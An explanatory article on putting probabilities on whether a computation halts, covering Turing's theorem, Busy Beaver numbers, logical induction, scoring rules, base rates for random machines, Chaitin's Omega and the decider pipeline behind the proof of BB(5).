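# Estimating the Probability That a Computation Will Halt

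## What it means to put a probability on halting

Some computer programs eventually stop, and others run forever. Estimating the probability that a program will halt means assigning a number between 0 and 1 to the statement "this program eventually stops", using limited computing time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether every program halts, so anyone who needs an answer about an arbitrary program must sometimes act on a degree of belief. Research on logical uncertainty covers beliefs like this, about facts that already follow from what a person knows. Probabilistic numerics similarly assigns probabilities to the unknown error in a numerical calculation, such as an integral. More practical research uses records of past runs to predict how long real programs will take.

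### Machines and steps

A program is a finite list of instructions. To count its steps exactly, theorists usually rewrite it as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* describes a standard version. The machine has a tape of cells that is infinite in both directions, with a 0 or a 1 in each cell, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. It is always in one of n states, and it starts in the first state on a tape of all 0s. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine whether the machine halts and, if it doesn't, which symbol it writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next.

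Aaronson's example with two states, A and B, has this as its whole program:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

This machine halts on its sixth step and leaves four 1s on the tape. If a programmer replaced the "halt" entry with any other instruction, the machine would run forever, since nothing in the table could stop it. In the hard cases, the table has a halt entry, but the machine may never reach it.

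An n-state table has 2n entries, and each can be filled in 4n + 1 ways, so there are (4n + 1)²ⁿ machines with n states. That makes 6,561 machines for two states and about 16.7 trillion for five.

### Why no program decides halting for all programs

Turing's proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program P and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever" for P on x. We could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out what P does when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

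Starting every machine on a blank tape does not help. For any machine and any input, a programmer can build a second machine that first writes the input on the tape and then behaves like the original. (Programs such as D, which defy whoever forecasts them, make trouble for probabilities as well.)

The theorem does not rule out correct answers for particular programs. For any single program, either the trivial procedure that prints "halts" or the one that prints "runs forever" is right, and the difficulty is knowing which.

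Calude and Stay observe in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that anyone can recognise a halting computation by running it, and that the main difficulty is detecting the programs that never halt. If a program is still running after a million or a trillion steps, we know only that it does not halt within that many steps. Proving that it never halts requires an argument that covers all future steps.

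Calude and Stay consider a toy machine with only eight programs, each three bits long. Two programs halt at step 1, four more halt, one each at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and the other two never halt. An observer at step 5 sees six programs still running and cannot tell from the step count alone which four will halt.

### Conjectures as halting questions

It can be very hard to judge whether a short program will halt, because even a short program can search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, try every way of splitting each into two smaller numbers, and stop at the first even number for which no split gives two primes. This program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

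Aaronson describes a 27-state Turing machine that does this. Leng (2024) verified the construction in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then reduced it to 25 states. The 25-state machine's table has fifty entries, and nobody knows whether the machine halts.

The same translation works for any claim that a single finite counterexample would refute. In *Measuring Decidability as Related to Busy Beaver Numbers*, Tandi, Gonzalez-Hendrix and Brown (2026) built two such machines. One halts if and only if some n above 7 makes n! + 1 a perfect square (Brocard's problem), and the other halts if and only if there is a Fermat prime beyond 65,537. The translation fails for the twin prime conjecture, which claims that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. No single finite counterexample could refute that claim, so a plain search has no condition on which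 to halt.

The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of primes, does have this form, and its recent history shows that belief about a program can change without anyone running it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. We therefore know that any machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false will run forever, which we could not have established by running it.

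### The Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, among those that do halt when started on a blank tape. It exists because there are only finitely many n-state machines. If an n-state machine started on a blank tape is still running after BB(n) steps, it will never halt.

Knowing BB(n) would let us determine whether each machine of size n halts. A machine still running after BB(n) steps will never halt, because BB(n) is the longest run of any machine of that size that does halt. Any upper bound on BB(n) would work equally well. No program can compute such a bound for every n, because that program could be used to solve the halting problem.

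The first five busy beaver values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), a team made up mostly of amateurs established the fifth in 2024. A five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will never halt, and an ordinary computer can run that many steps quickly, so probabilities are unnecessary for machines of this size.

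The method can't be used with six states because, although a cutoff exists mathematically, no one could ever run a machine up to it. The value of BB(6) is unknown, and the best lower bound in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, from June 2025, is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. The 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Its value is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third.

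Aaronson considers a machine that searches for a contradiction in a chosen system of axioms. If the axioms are sound, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove this. If the machine has k states, the system also cannot prove the value of the Busy Beaver number BB(k), because a proof of that value, combined with a check of the machine's first BB(k) steps, would prove that the machine runs forever. The same is true for every larger number of states, so any one system of axioms can prove the values of only finitely many Busy Beaver numbers.

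### Probability for a fixed fact

The Goldbach machine's fifty entries already determine whether it halts, so it may seem odd to say that it halts with probability 0.03.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. A person may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on an unseen coin toss, and then only an observation can help. Or the person may know both the program and the input but not have had time to work out the result, and then thinking alone can change their mind. In this second case, a probability of 0.03 is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, held by someone who has reasoned for a while and run out of time.

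Standard probability theory does not allow such a number. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A logical truth follows from every statement, including those with probability 1, so it must have probability 1 from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7. If the digit is 8, then even before doing any arithmetic, anyone who obeys the axioms must be practically certain that it is not 7. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

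Under the probability axioms, a machine that halts must be given probability 1 of halting, because its finite run is a proof that it halts. A machine that can be proved from basic arithmetic to run forever must be given probability 0. The axioms allow other values only for machines that run forever without any such proof. Telling those machines from the rest would itself solve the halting problem, so anyone who could follow the axioms would not need probabilities.

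Garrabrant and colleagues cite I. J. Good (1950) and Ian Hacking (1967) for early discussions of how to weaken the theory. Hacking's paper, reprinted as *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012), considers a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking would require certainty only about logical truths that the person knows to be logical truths. A credence strictly between 0 and 1 is permissible until somebody has found the proof.

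Hacking's change specifies when an intermediate credence is allowed but gives very little guidance on which one to hold. Haim Gaifman and later writers built formal systems to supply that guidance. The change does restore the ordinary use of evidence. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues recall hearing that Olivier Ramaré had proved that every even number is a sum of at most six primes, and being tempted to raise their credence in Goldbach's conjecture.

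A result from 2026 offers a cleaner example. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model proved a weakened form of the conjecture, with a check in Lean. In this form, every even number above 2 is a sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Primes have exactly one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture implies the weaker claim. Write G for Goldbach and W for the weaker claim. Bayes' theorem then gives

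P(G given W) = P(G) / P(W).

Suppose a mathematician had credence 0.95 in G and 0.98 in W. Learning that W has been proved raises the credence in G to about 0.97 and lowers the credence that the Goldbach machine halts from 0.05 to about 0.03. The gain is small because W was already very likely. Under the standard axioms there would be no gain, because W is provable and so would have had probability 1 before anyone proved it.

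### Scoring a credence

If someone assigns probability 2/3 to the statement that a program halts, and it does halt, that is little evidence of whether 2/3 was a good estimate. A forecaster's probabilities are easier to assess over many programs. The forecaster is calibrated if about a fraction p of the statements assigned probability p turn out to be true.

Calibration alone does not show how much a forecaster knows. At step 5 of Calude and Stay's toy machine, four of the six remaining programs will halt, so a forecaster who assigns 2/3 to each of them is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who assigns 1 to the four that halt and 0 to the other two is also perfectly calibrated, but knows which programs will halt.

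Scoring rules reward both qualities. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the credence in halting and o is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not. The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both, though some authors flip the sign of the log score. The table gives the scores of forecasters who each assign a single credence to all six programs.

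| Credence in halting | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.637 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.277 | 0.838 |
| 0 | 0.667 | infinite |

For the first row, each of the four halting programs adds (1 − 2/3)² = 1/9 to the total squared error, and each of the other two adds (2/3)² = 4/9. The total is 12/9, and dividing it by the six programs gives a Brier score of 0.222.

It is no accident that 2/3 does best. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a true credence. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If the true credence is c and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

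c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c),

which is smallest when p = c. The plain distance between p and o lacks this property: a forecaster with credence 2/3 would expect the best result from stating 1.

Scoring also requires knowing the outcomes. In the toy example they are all known. If a real program runs forever, the forecaster can't score the prediction until somebody proves that the program never halts.

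### A forecaster that is always right in the end

The rule "answer 0 until the program halts, then answer 1" converges to the correct answer for every program. If the program never halts, every answer is correct. If it halts at step t, the answers are wrong before step t and correct from then on. This does not conflict with Turing's theorem, because a person watching the answers cannot tell whether a 0 will later change to 1.

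The rule is worthless as a forecast because it only indicates whether the program has halted yet, which the observer can already see. In the last row of the table, the rule gives probability 0 at step 5 to six programs, four of which will halt, although its score is perfect by step 16.

The log score is more useful than the Brier score for anyone who cares about rare late halts. If only one in a thousand of the programs still running will ever halt, always answering 0 gives a Brier score of 0.001, and always answering 0.001 gives 0.000999, which is hardly better. The log score is infinite for the first answer and about 0.008 for the second.

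Garrabrant and colleagues require more than convergence. Given an infinite list of statements that some fast program can write out, the reasoner must have a good credence in the nth statement by day n. They say a reasoner assigns the probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the list "in a timely manner" if, for every ε > 0, there is an N such that on every day n after N, the credence in statement n is within ε of pₙ.

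Suppose the nth program on a list counts up to 2ⁿ and stops, and each day allows one step of running. Anyone who reads the code can see that every program halts. Yet for every n, the rule still assigns program n a probability of 0 on day n, even though it eventually reaches the correct value for each program.

A timely reasoner would avoid that failure only after day N, and the definition sets no limit on how large N may be, so it could still be badly wrong about every program anyone will ever ask about. Someone with an hour of computing time needs credences that are calibrated by the end of that hour.

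## Choosing a starting probability

Before anyone reads or runs a program, the only evidence about it is where it came from. A sensible starting probability is the base rate, which is the share of halting programs in the class the program came from. But a program belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ enormously.

Even one-state Turing machines have no single base rate of halting, because the rate depends on the format used to write their tables. Started on a blank tape, such a machine either halts on its first step or moves to another blank cell in the same state and repeats this forever, so only the table entry for reading a blank (0) matters. In Aaronson's format there are five ways to fill that entry, one of which is "halt", so a table filled in at random halts with probability 1/5. Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short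 Strings*, use a format in which the halting instruction also writes a 0 or a 1, so two of the six possible entries halt and the probability is 1/3. If the halting instruction also moves the head left or right, four of eight entries halt and the probability is 1/2. The machines can carry out the same computations in all three formats, which differ only in the number of ways to write "halt".

### Programs as strings of bits

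Theorists often write programs as strings of 0s and 1s and ask what share of the N-bit strings halt on a universal machine, one that can run the programs of every other machine. Calude and Stay show that the answer depends on whether the machine is self-delimiting. On a self-delimiting machine, no halting program is the beginning of another, so the machine needs no marker at the end of a program.

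Suppose a self-delimiting universal machine reads its program from a series of fair coin flips. Its probability of halting is called Chaitin's Omega, after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that halts,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Each term is the chance that the flips begin with p. These events exclude one another, so the sum cannot exceed 1. The terms for programs of length N add up to the share of N-bit strings that halt, so Ω is also the sum of those shares over all N. An infinite sum of positive numbers can only stay below 1 if the numbers shrink towards 0. On a self-delimiting machine, then, the share of N-bit programs that halt tends to 0.

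Omega (Ω) is the correct starting probability for a coin-flip program, but computing it would solve the halting problem. Delahaye and Zenil describe how its first n bits would determine which programs of up to n bits halt. The procedure runs all programs in parallel, adds 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p halts, and stops when the total reaches the number formed by those n bits. If another program of n bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω, which is impossible, so the programs of that length still running must run forever. No program can therefore compute more than finitely many digits of Ω. Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, found the first 64 bits of one Omega number by solving the halting problem for programs of up to 84 bits on their chosen machine.

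Other universal machines behave differently. Calude and Stay consider one that reads i zeros and a 1, then runs the ith machine from a fixed list with the rest of the string as input. If the ith machine halts on every input, as some machine on the list does, then every string that starts with i zeros and a 1 halts. Those strings make up 2^(−(i+1)) of all long strings, so the halting share never falls below that amount. Another machine on the list never halts, so the share also stays a fixed distance below 1.

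*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) proves that on every "optimal" machine, the share of programs of up to n bits that halt has no limit as n grows. A machine is optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest on any given rival machine. The paper also proves that for any computable formula, the gap between its value and the true share stays above some positive number for all but finitely many n.

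Anyone who knew how many programs of up to n bits halt could run them all until that many had stopped, and would then know that the rest never halt. Specifying that count takes about n bits, even for someone who knows n. A formula accurate to within 2^(−d) would supply roughly the first d of those bits, leaving only about n − d to specify, so d cannot grow without limit. The theorem does not give the size of the unavoidable gap, which for a particular machine might be too small to matter in practice.

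Two equally powerful languages can even have opposite base rates. *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (David, Grygiel and colleagues, 2009) compares the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every program is a function, with combinatory logic, which has no variables and builds programs from the symbols K, S and I. As programs get longer, the share that must terminate, whatever the order of evaluation, tends to 1 in the lambda calculus and to 0 in combinatory logic. Any fixed fragment, including one that runs forever, appears in almost every long combinatory program, whereas a fixed self-contained fragment almost never appears in a long lambda calculus program. Translating between the languages preserves termination but changes program length, so a typical program in one language becomes an unusual program in the other.

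### When almost every program is easy

In one common model, an algorithm can settle almost every case. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, use Turing machines whose tape has a left end. The head starts on the leftmost cell, and if it tries to move left from there it falls off and the computation stops. They prove that there is a set B of programs with three properties:

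- the share of n-state programs that belong to B tends to 1 as n grows;
- a fast algorithm can tell whether a program is in B;
- a fast algorithm can tell whether a program in B halts.

B contains the programs that halt or fall off the tape before repeating a state. Checking this takes at most n steps, because a program with n states must repeat one by then.

B contains almost every program when n is large. We can generate a random program by filling in its table one entry at a time, as the machine needs it. When n is large, the first few steps almost always lead to states the machine has not used before. A new state's instruction has not yet been chosen, so it is equally likely to send the head left or right, and the head therefore moves like a random walk. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk, starting beside an edge, eventually goes over it with probability 1. For any ε, we can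 choose k large enough that the walk falls off within k steps with probability close to 1, and then choose n large enough that states rarely repeat within those k steps. The share of programs outside B is then below ε.

The starting odds in this model depend entirely on whether we count falling off the tape as halting. The halting share tends to 1 if we do and to 0 if we don't. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out a similar problem with ordinary programming languages, where almost all programs would be trivial if every text with a syntax error counted as a program.

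The convergence in the theorem is also very slow. The chance that a random walk has not fallen off after k steps shrinks only as 1/√k, and a random program with n states typically repeats a state after about √n steps. Together, these give a rough estimate of 0.8/n^(1/4) for the share of programs outside B. This share is about a quarter at 100 states and falls below 1% only at around 41 million states.

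The proof fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, because the head has no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov had only a weaker result for that case, that about 13.5% of machines with large tables (a share of 1/e²) have no halting instruction and so run forever. This share also depends on the format. With Aaronson's single "halt" entry, it is (20/21)¹⁰, or about 61%, for five states. When Bienvenu and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether an algorithm could decide halting for almost all machines with a two-way tape.

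Later work distinguishes generic algorithms, which are never wrong but may give no answer on a vanishing share of programs, from coarse algorithms, which always answer but may be wrong on a vanishing share. Hamkins and Miasnikov's result provides both kinds for one-way machines, but Bienvenu and colleagues prove that neither exists for an optimal machine. If giving no answer counts as an error, every algorithm's error rate on an optimal machine stays above some positive number at all large program lengths, even if the algorithm can use random coin flips. Hard programs make up a vanishing share of the one-way machines only because that format produces so many trivial programs.

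A partial exception shows how useful a good base rate would be. Let r be a number just below the highest level to which the share of programs that halt keeps returning as programs get longer. The share then exceeds r at infinitely many lengths. An algorithm that is given r finds such a length, runs all programs of that length until a share r of them have halted, and declares that the rest never will. If r is close enough to that level, the error rate is as small as we like at infinitely many lengths. A suitable r exists, but there is no general method for finding it.

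### Measured base rates

For small machines, researchers have counted how many halt. Delahaye and Zenil ran every machine with up to four states for the known Busy Beaver number of steps, which is enough to determine whether each one halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the 2024 proof of BB(5), gives counts for two to five states, but from a much shorter list of machines.

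| States | Share of all tables that halt | Halting machines on the short list | Machines on the short list | Share of the short list that halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 30.4% | 19 | 61 | 31.1% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 1,772 | 5,417 | 32.7% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 249,693 | 858,909 | 29.1% |
| 5 | – | 48,379,894 | 181,385,789 | 26.7% |

The program builds the short list starting from a machine with an empty table. It runs each machine until it reaches a blank entry, which counts as halting, and then adds a new machine to the list for each useful way of filling the blank. If a machine runs forever without reaching a blank, its remaining entries are never used, so the program leaves them blank. The list keeps only one of any group of machines that differ only in the names of their states or in swapping left and right, and it omits completely filled tables, which have nowhere to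 halt. This reduces 16.7 trillion five-state tables to about 181 million machines.

They also change what the percentages mean. A five-state machine whose first instruction is to write a 0, move right and stay in state A will repeat that instruction forever, whatever the other nine entries contain. The short list of 181 million machines includes it once, but it represents 21⁹ tables, or one in every 21 possible tables. The figure of 26.7% is therefore the right starting probability for a machine picked from the list, but not for a table filled in at random.

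A base rate can be well known even when some individual cases are unresolved. Blanchard and colleagues report that the six-state list has about 33 billion machines, of which about 1,214 were still holdouts, machines that nobody had shown to halt or to run forever. The holdouts make up about four in every hundred million, so they could hardly affect the overall halting share, although they are the remaining obstacle to determining BB(6).

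Random machine code for a more conventional computer halts less often. Langdon and Poli analysed and simulated random programs for the T7, a simple computer with finite memory, jumps and conditional branches, in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures* (2006). They found that the share of programs that halt approaches zero as programs get longer. Calude and Stay cite their estimate of about N^(−1/2) for programs of length N, which would be 10% at length 100 and 1% at length 10,000.

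None of these figures is much use for estimating whether software written by people will halt, because programmers usually intend their programs either to finish or to keep running. Collections of test programs for verification tools have known shares of programs that halt, but those shares partly depend on which programs the organisers chose to include.

### One machine with two starting probabilities

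Suppose a colleague sends us the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and we do not recognise it. If we know it was picked at random from the full list of 181,385,789 machines, our starting probability that it halts should be 0.267.

Suppose instead that the colleague picked the machine from the harder cases, which the first stage of the BB(5) proof left undecided. That stage ran each machine for a limited time, looking for a halt or a repeating loop, and settled 175,373,810 of them. Of the 6,011,979 that remained, only 183 halt, so our starting probability should be 183/6,011,979, or about 0.00003.

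Each number is calibrated for its own way of drawing machines. This machine halts, so the first number gets a log score of 1.3 and the second gets a much worse 10.4. But one machine is a poor test. Over all 6,011,979 harder cases, always forecasting 0.267 gives an average log score of 0.31, while always forecasting 0.00003 gives about 0.00035. Anyone who knows that the first stage failed to settle the machine should use the second number, even if the colleague originally picked the machine from the full list.

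The narrowest class the program is known to belong to is generally the best one to use, as long as it has enough settled cases to give a reliable estimate of the share that halt. The 183 halting machines are enough here. If we kept narrowing the class, it would eventually contain only this machine, and we would have no settled cases to count.

When the source is uncertain, we can mix the classes. If we give probability w to the full list and 1 − w to the harder cases, the starting credence is

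w × 0.267 + (1 − w) × 0.00003,

which is about 0.13 when w = 1/2. If we then run the first-stage check and it fails to settle the machine, the credence drops to 0.00003 whatever w was, because the unsettled machines are the same on both lists.

Sometimes a program's text shows which source it came from. We can use this evidence by multiplying each source's weight by the probability that it would produce exactly this text, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. There are 101⁵⁰ possible 25-state tables, so filling one in at random would produce the Goldbach machine with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A person trying to encode a famous conjecture in a small machine is far more likely to produce it. Almost any initial weights therefore lead to the same conclusion, so the starting probability should be based on the halting share of programs that search for counterexamples to long-standing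 conjectures, not that of random tables.

Mixing worsens our forecasts only slightly if many programs come from the same unknown source and we update the weights after each outcome. The mixture gives any sequence of outcomes at least w times the probability that a source with initial weight w gives it, so its total log score can be worse than that source's by at most −ln(w). With two equally weighted sources, the mixture's total score is worse than either source's by at most about 0.69, however many programs we forecast.

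The mixture could in principle include every computable source. Delahaye and Zenil describe the universal distribution, which gives each string the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips outputs it. For any computable method of generating strings, the universal distribution gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the method assigns it. But the universal distribution is uncomputable, so in practice a forecaster must choose a few plausible sources and weight them by judgement.

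## Trying to prove the answer first

Once we have a starting probability, it makes sense to spend the first part of a computing budget looking for a proof that the machine halts or that it never does. A proof replaces the starting probability with 1 or 0, and methods that need little computation can find one for most small machines. A failed attempt is also useful, because it can change the probability by a factor of hundreds.

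Programs called deciders make these attempts. A decider takes a machine, always finishes, and returns "halts", "runs forever" or "unknown". Its first two answers are always correct, but by Turing's theorem every decider must return "unknown" for some machines. The simplest way to prove that a machine runs forever is to show that it has begun to repeat itself.

### Machines that repeat themselves

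A machine's configuration consists of its state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. Each configuration completely determines the next one, so if the same configuration occurs twice, the machine will repeat the steps in between forever. This two-state machine is an example:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, go to B |
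| B | write 0, move left, go to A | halt |

If the cells are numbered from the starting cell, which is cell 0, then after step 1 the head is on cell 1 in state B, and the only 1 on the tape is in cell 0. Step 2 moves the head back to cell 0 in state A, and step 3 returns it to cell 1 in state B. Neither step changes the tape, so the configurations after steps 1 and 3 are identical and the machine runs forever. A decider can find such cycles by storing every configuration and checking each new one against the list, up to a step limit.

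Now change one entry, so that a machine reading 1 in state A stays in A instead of going to B:

| After step | State | Head on cell | Cells 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 6 | A | 2 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 7 | B | 3 | 1 1 1 0 |

No configuration recurs, because the row of 1s keeps growing. But every three steps the head repeats the same moves one cell further to the right. A machine like this is called a translated cycler.

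Blanchard, Deka and colleagues prove in *Turing machines deciders, part I* (2025) that a simple test for this behaviour is correct. The test records each moment when the head reaches a cell for the first time, and picks two such moments on the same side of the tape with the machine in the same state. Let L be the furthest the head moves back from the first of these cells before it reaches the second. If the cell under the head and the L cells behind it hold the same symbols at both moments, the machine never halts. Everything ahead of the head is blank both times, so the machine must repeat the moves it made between the first two cells, reaching a third new cell with the same surroundings, and so on forever.

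In the example, the machine is in state B at steps 1 and 4, and both times the head is on a 0 with a 1 behind it. The head moves back only one cell between those steps, so four steps are enough for a proof.

About 86% of the loops that Blanchard and colleagues detected among five-state machines were translated cyclers, and the rest were exact cycles. A limit of 130 steps was enough to settle 175,318,263 machines, including those that halted within it. But some loops start far too late for this method to detect. One five-state machine, Skelet #1, starts repeating only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each repetition takes more than 8 billion steps.

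### Sets a machine can never leave

Many machines run forever without repeating in either way. This one sweeps back and forth across a block of 1s and adds another 1 at each end:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move left, stay in B |
| C | halt | write 1, move right, go to A |

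Each sweep is longer than the last, so both loop tests return "unknown" however long we let them run. We can instead look for a set of configurations that the machine can never leave. Blanchard and colleagues give three conditions:

- the set contains the starting configuration;
- from any configuration in the set, one step leads to another configuration in the set;
- no configuration in the set halts.

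If any set meets all three conditions, the machine runs forever. The set can include configurations the machine never visits, which often makes it much easier to describe than the sequence of configurations the machine actually visits.

For the sweeping machine, we can use all the configurations in which the tape is blank except for one unbroken block of 1s, possibly empty, with the head in one of these places:

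- in state A, on the block or on the first 0 to its right (or anywhere, if the block is empty);
- in state B, on any 1 in the block except the rightmost, or on the 0 just to the left of the block;
- in state C, on the block.

The blank starting tape is in the set because its block is empty. In state A, the head moves right along the block to the first 0, changes it to a 1 to extend the block's right end, and steps left in state B. In state B, it moves left to the first 0, changes it to a 1 to extend the left end, and steps right onto the block in state C. It then moves right in state A. Every move stays within the set. The machine halts only if it reads a 0 in state C, which never happens in the set, so it runs forever.

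This set is a regular language, which means that a device with a fixed amount of memory could check whether a tape belongs to it by reading the tape once from left to right. Most of the deciders in the BB(5) proof search for sets of this kind. The most productive, the n-gram decider, keeps only a limited view of the machine: the state, the symbol under the head and the n cells on each side. When the head moves, a cell comes into view whose contents the decider has not kept. The decider tries every pattern it has recorded on that side of the head that matches the cells still in view, adds each resulting view to a list, and continues until nothing new appears. If no view on the finished list halts, the machine runs forever.

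With n = 1, the list for the sweeping machine has eleven views, and none of them has the machine reading 0 in state C. Some of the eleven never occur in the real run. A halting view might also never occur, so the decider must return "unknown" when it finds one. A larger n, or a record of the head's recent visits to each cell, rules out more of these false views. Adding a short history to each cell settled another 887,093 five-state machines.

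Working backwards from the halting instruction can also help. In their paper on deciders, Blanchard and colleagues describe a five-state machine whose first 10,000 steps look very complex. Working back from a halt, they reach a contradiction after three steps, so no run longer than three steps can end in a halt.

### Proving that a program stops

Running a program proves that it halts only if we can run it to the end. A ranking function can prove this without running the program. It assigns a natural number to each state the program can be in at the start of a pass through a loop, and every pass must make the number smaller. A natural number cannot keep decreasing forever, so the loop must end, and the starting value limits how many passes it can make.

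Suppose a program starts with x = 5 and y = 0 and repeats the following for as long as x is above 0. If y is above 0, it subtracts 1 from y. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from x and sets y to 10¹⁰⁰. We can use the ranking function

r = (10¹⁰⁰ + 1)x + y.

When the program subtracts 1 from y, r falls by 1. When it subtracts 1 from x, the first term falls by 10¹⁰⁰ + 1 and y rises from 0 to 10¹⁰⁰, so r again falls by 1. The loop therefore ends after 4 × 10¹⁰⁰ + 5 passes. No computer could run it to the end, and anyone watching it would see no sign that it was going to stop.

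If a user typed in the new value of y each time, we could not give a limit on the number of passes in advance, but we could still prove that the loop ends. We compare the pairs (x, y) like words in a dictionary, looking first at x and then, if the x values are equal, at y. Every pass lowers the pair, and it cannot fall forever because x can fall only five times, and between those falls y counts down from a finite number.

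Every program that halts has a ranking function, the number of passes remaining, but calculating that number may be as hard as deciding whether the program halts. The hard part is finding a formula we can check, and nobody has found one for the Collatz procedure, which halves even numbers, triples odd numbers and adds 1, and stops on reaching 1.

### Settling BB(5)

Blanchard and colleagues ran their deciders in sequence, passing each machine to the next decider until one determined whether it halts. The table simplifies the order, because the real program sometimes returned to an earlier decider with a higher limit.

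| Stage | Proved to run forever | Proved to halt | Machines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 | 6,011,979 |
| n-gram decider | 6,005,142 | 0 | 6,837 |
| Repeated word list | 6,577 | 0 | 260 |
| Finite automata | 40 | 0 | 220 |
| Running for 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 | 37 |
| Individual proofs and reductions | 37 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated-word method treats a short pattern that occurs several times in a row on the tape as one that might occur any number of times. In the finite-automata stage, the proof includes a ready-made set for each machine, and the program only checks that the set meets the three conditions. Of the last 37 machines, 24 reduce to machines that already had proofs. The other 13 needed their own proofs, and the proof for a machine called Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long.

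In 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released the whole argument as a program in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. The program lists the machines and checks every decider. Allen Brady, who had established the fourth Busy Beaver value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

A second system has since confirmed the result. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the proof into Lean. By 14 July the translation covered every machine except Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. The proof for Skelet #17 followed on 16 July and the one for Skelet #1 on 25 July, completing the translation. Lean and Coq have separate proof checkers, so a bug in just one checker could no longer explain the result.

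### What a failed decider is worth

If a decider returns "unknown", we can update our credence with Bayes' theorem. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a credence p:

odds of halting after = odds before × P(unknown | halts) / P(unknown | runs forever).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the share of halting machines that the decider fails to settle, and its denominator is the same share for machines that run forever.

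The unrecognised five-state machine that a colleague picked at random from the full list starts with a credence of 0.267 that it halts. The loop stage failed to settle 183 of the 48,379,894 halting machines, or about 0.0004%, and 4.5% of those that run forever. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.00008. If the loop stage fails to settle this machine, the credence falls to 0.00003, the figure we reached earlier by direct counting.

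The n-gram decider has the opposite effect. It can never prove that a machine halts, so it returns "unknown" for every halting machine. It returns "unknown" for only 0.11% of the machines still on the list that run forever. The likelihood ratio in favor of halting is therefore 1/0.0011, or about 900, which raises the credence from 0.00003 to 0.027. The repeated-word stage then leaves 77 of the 6,654 remaining machines that run forever undecided, for a ratio of about 86.

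| What we know about the machine | Credence that it halts |
|---|---|
| On the full list | 0.267 |
| Loop stage failed | 0.00003 |
| n-gram decider also failed | 0.027 |
| Repeated-word stage also failed | 0.70 |

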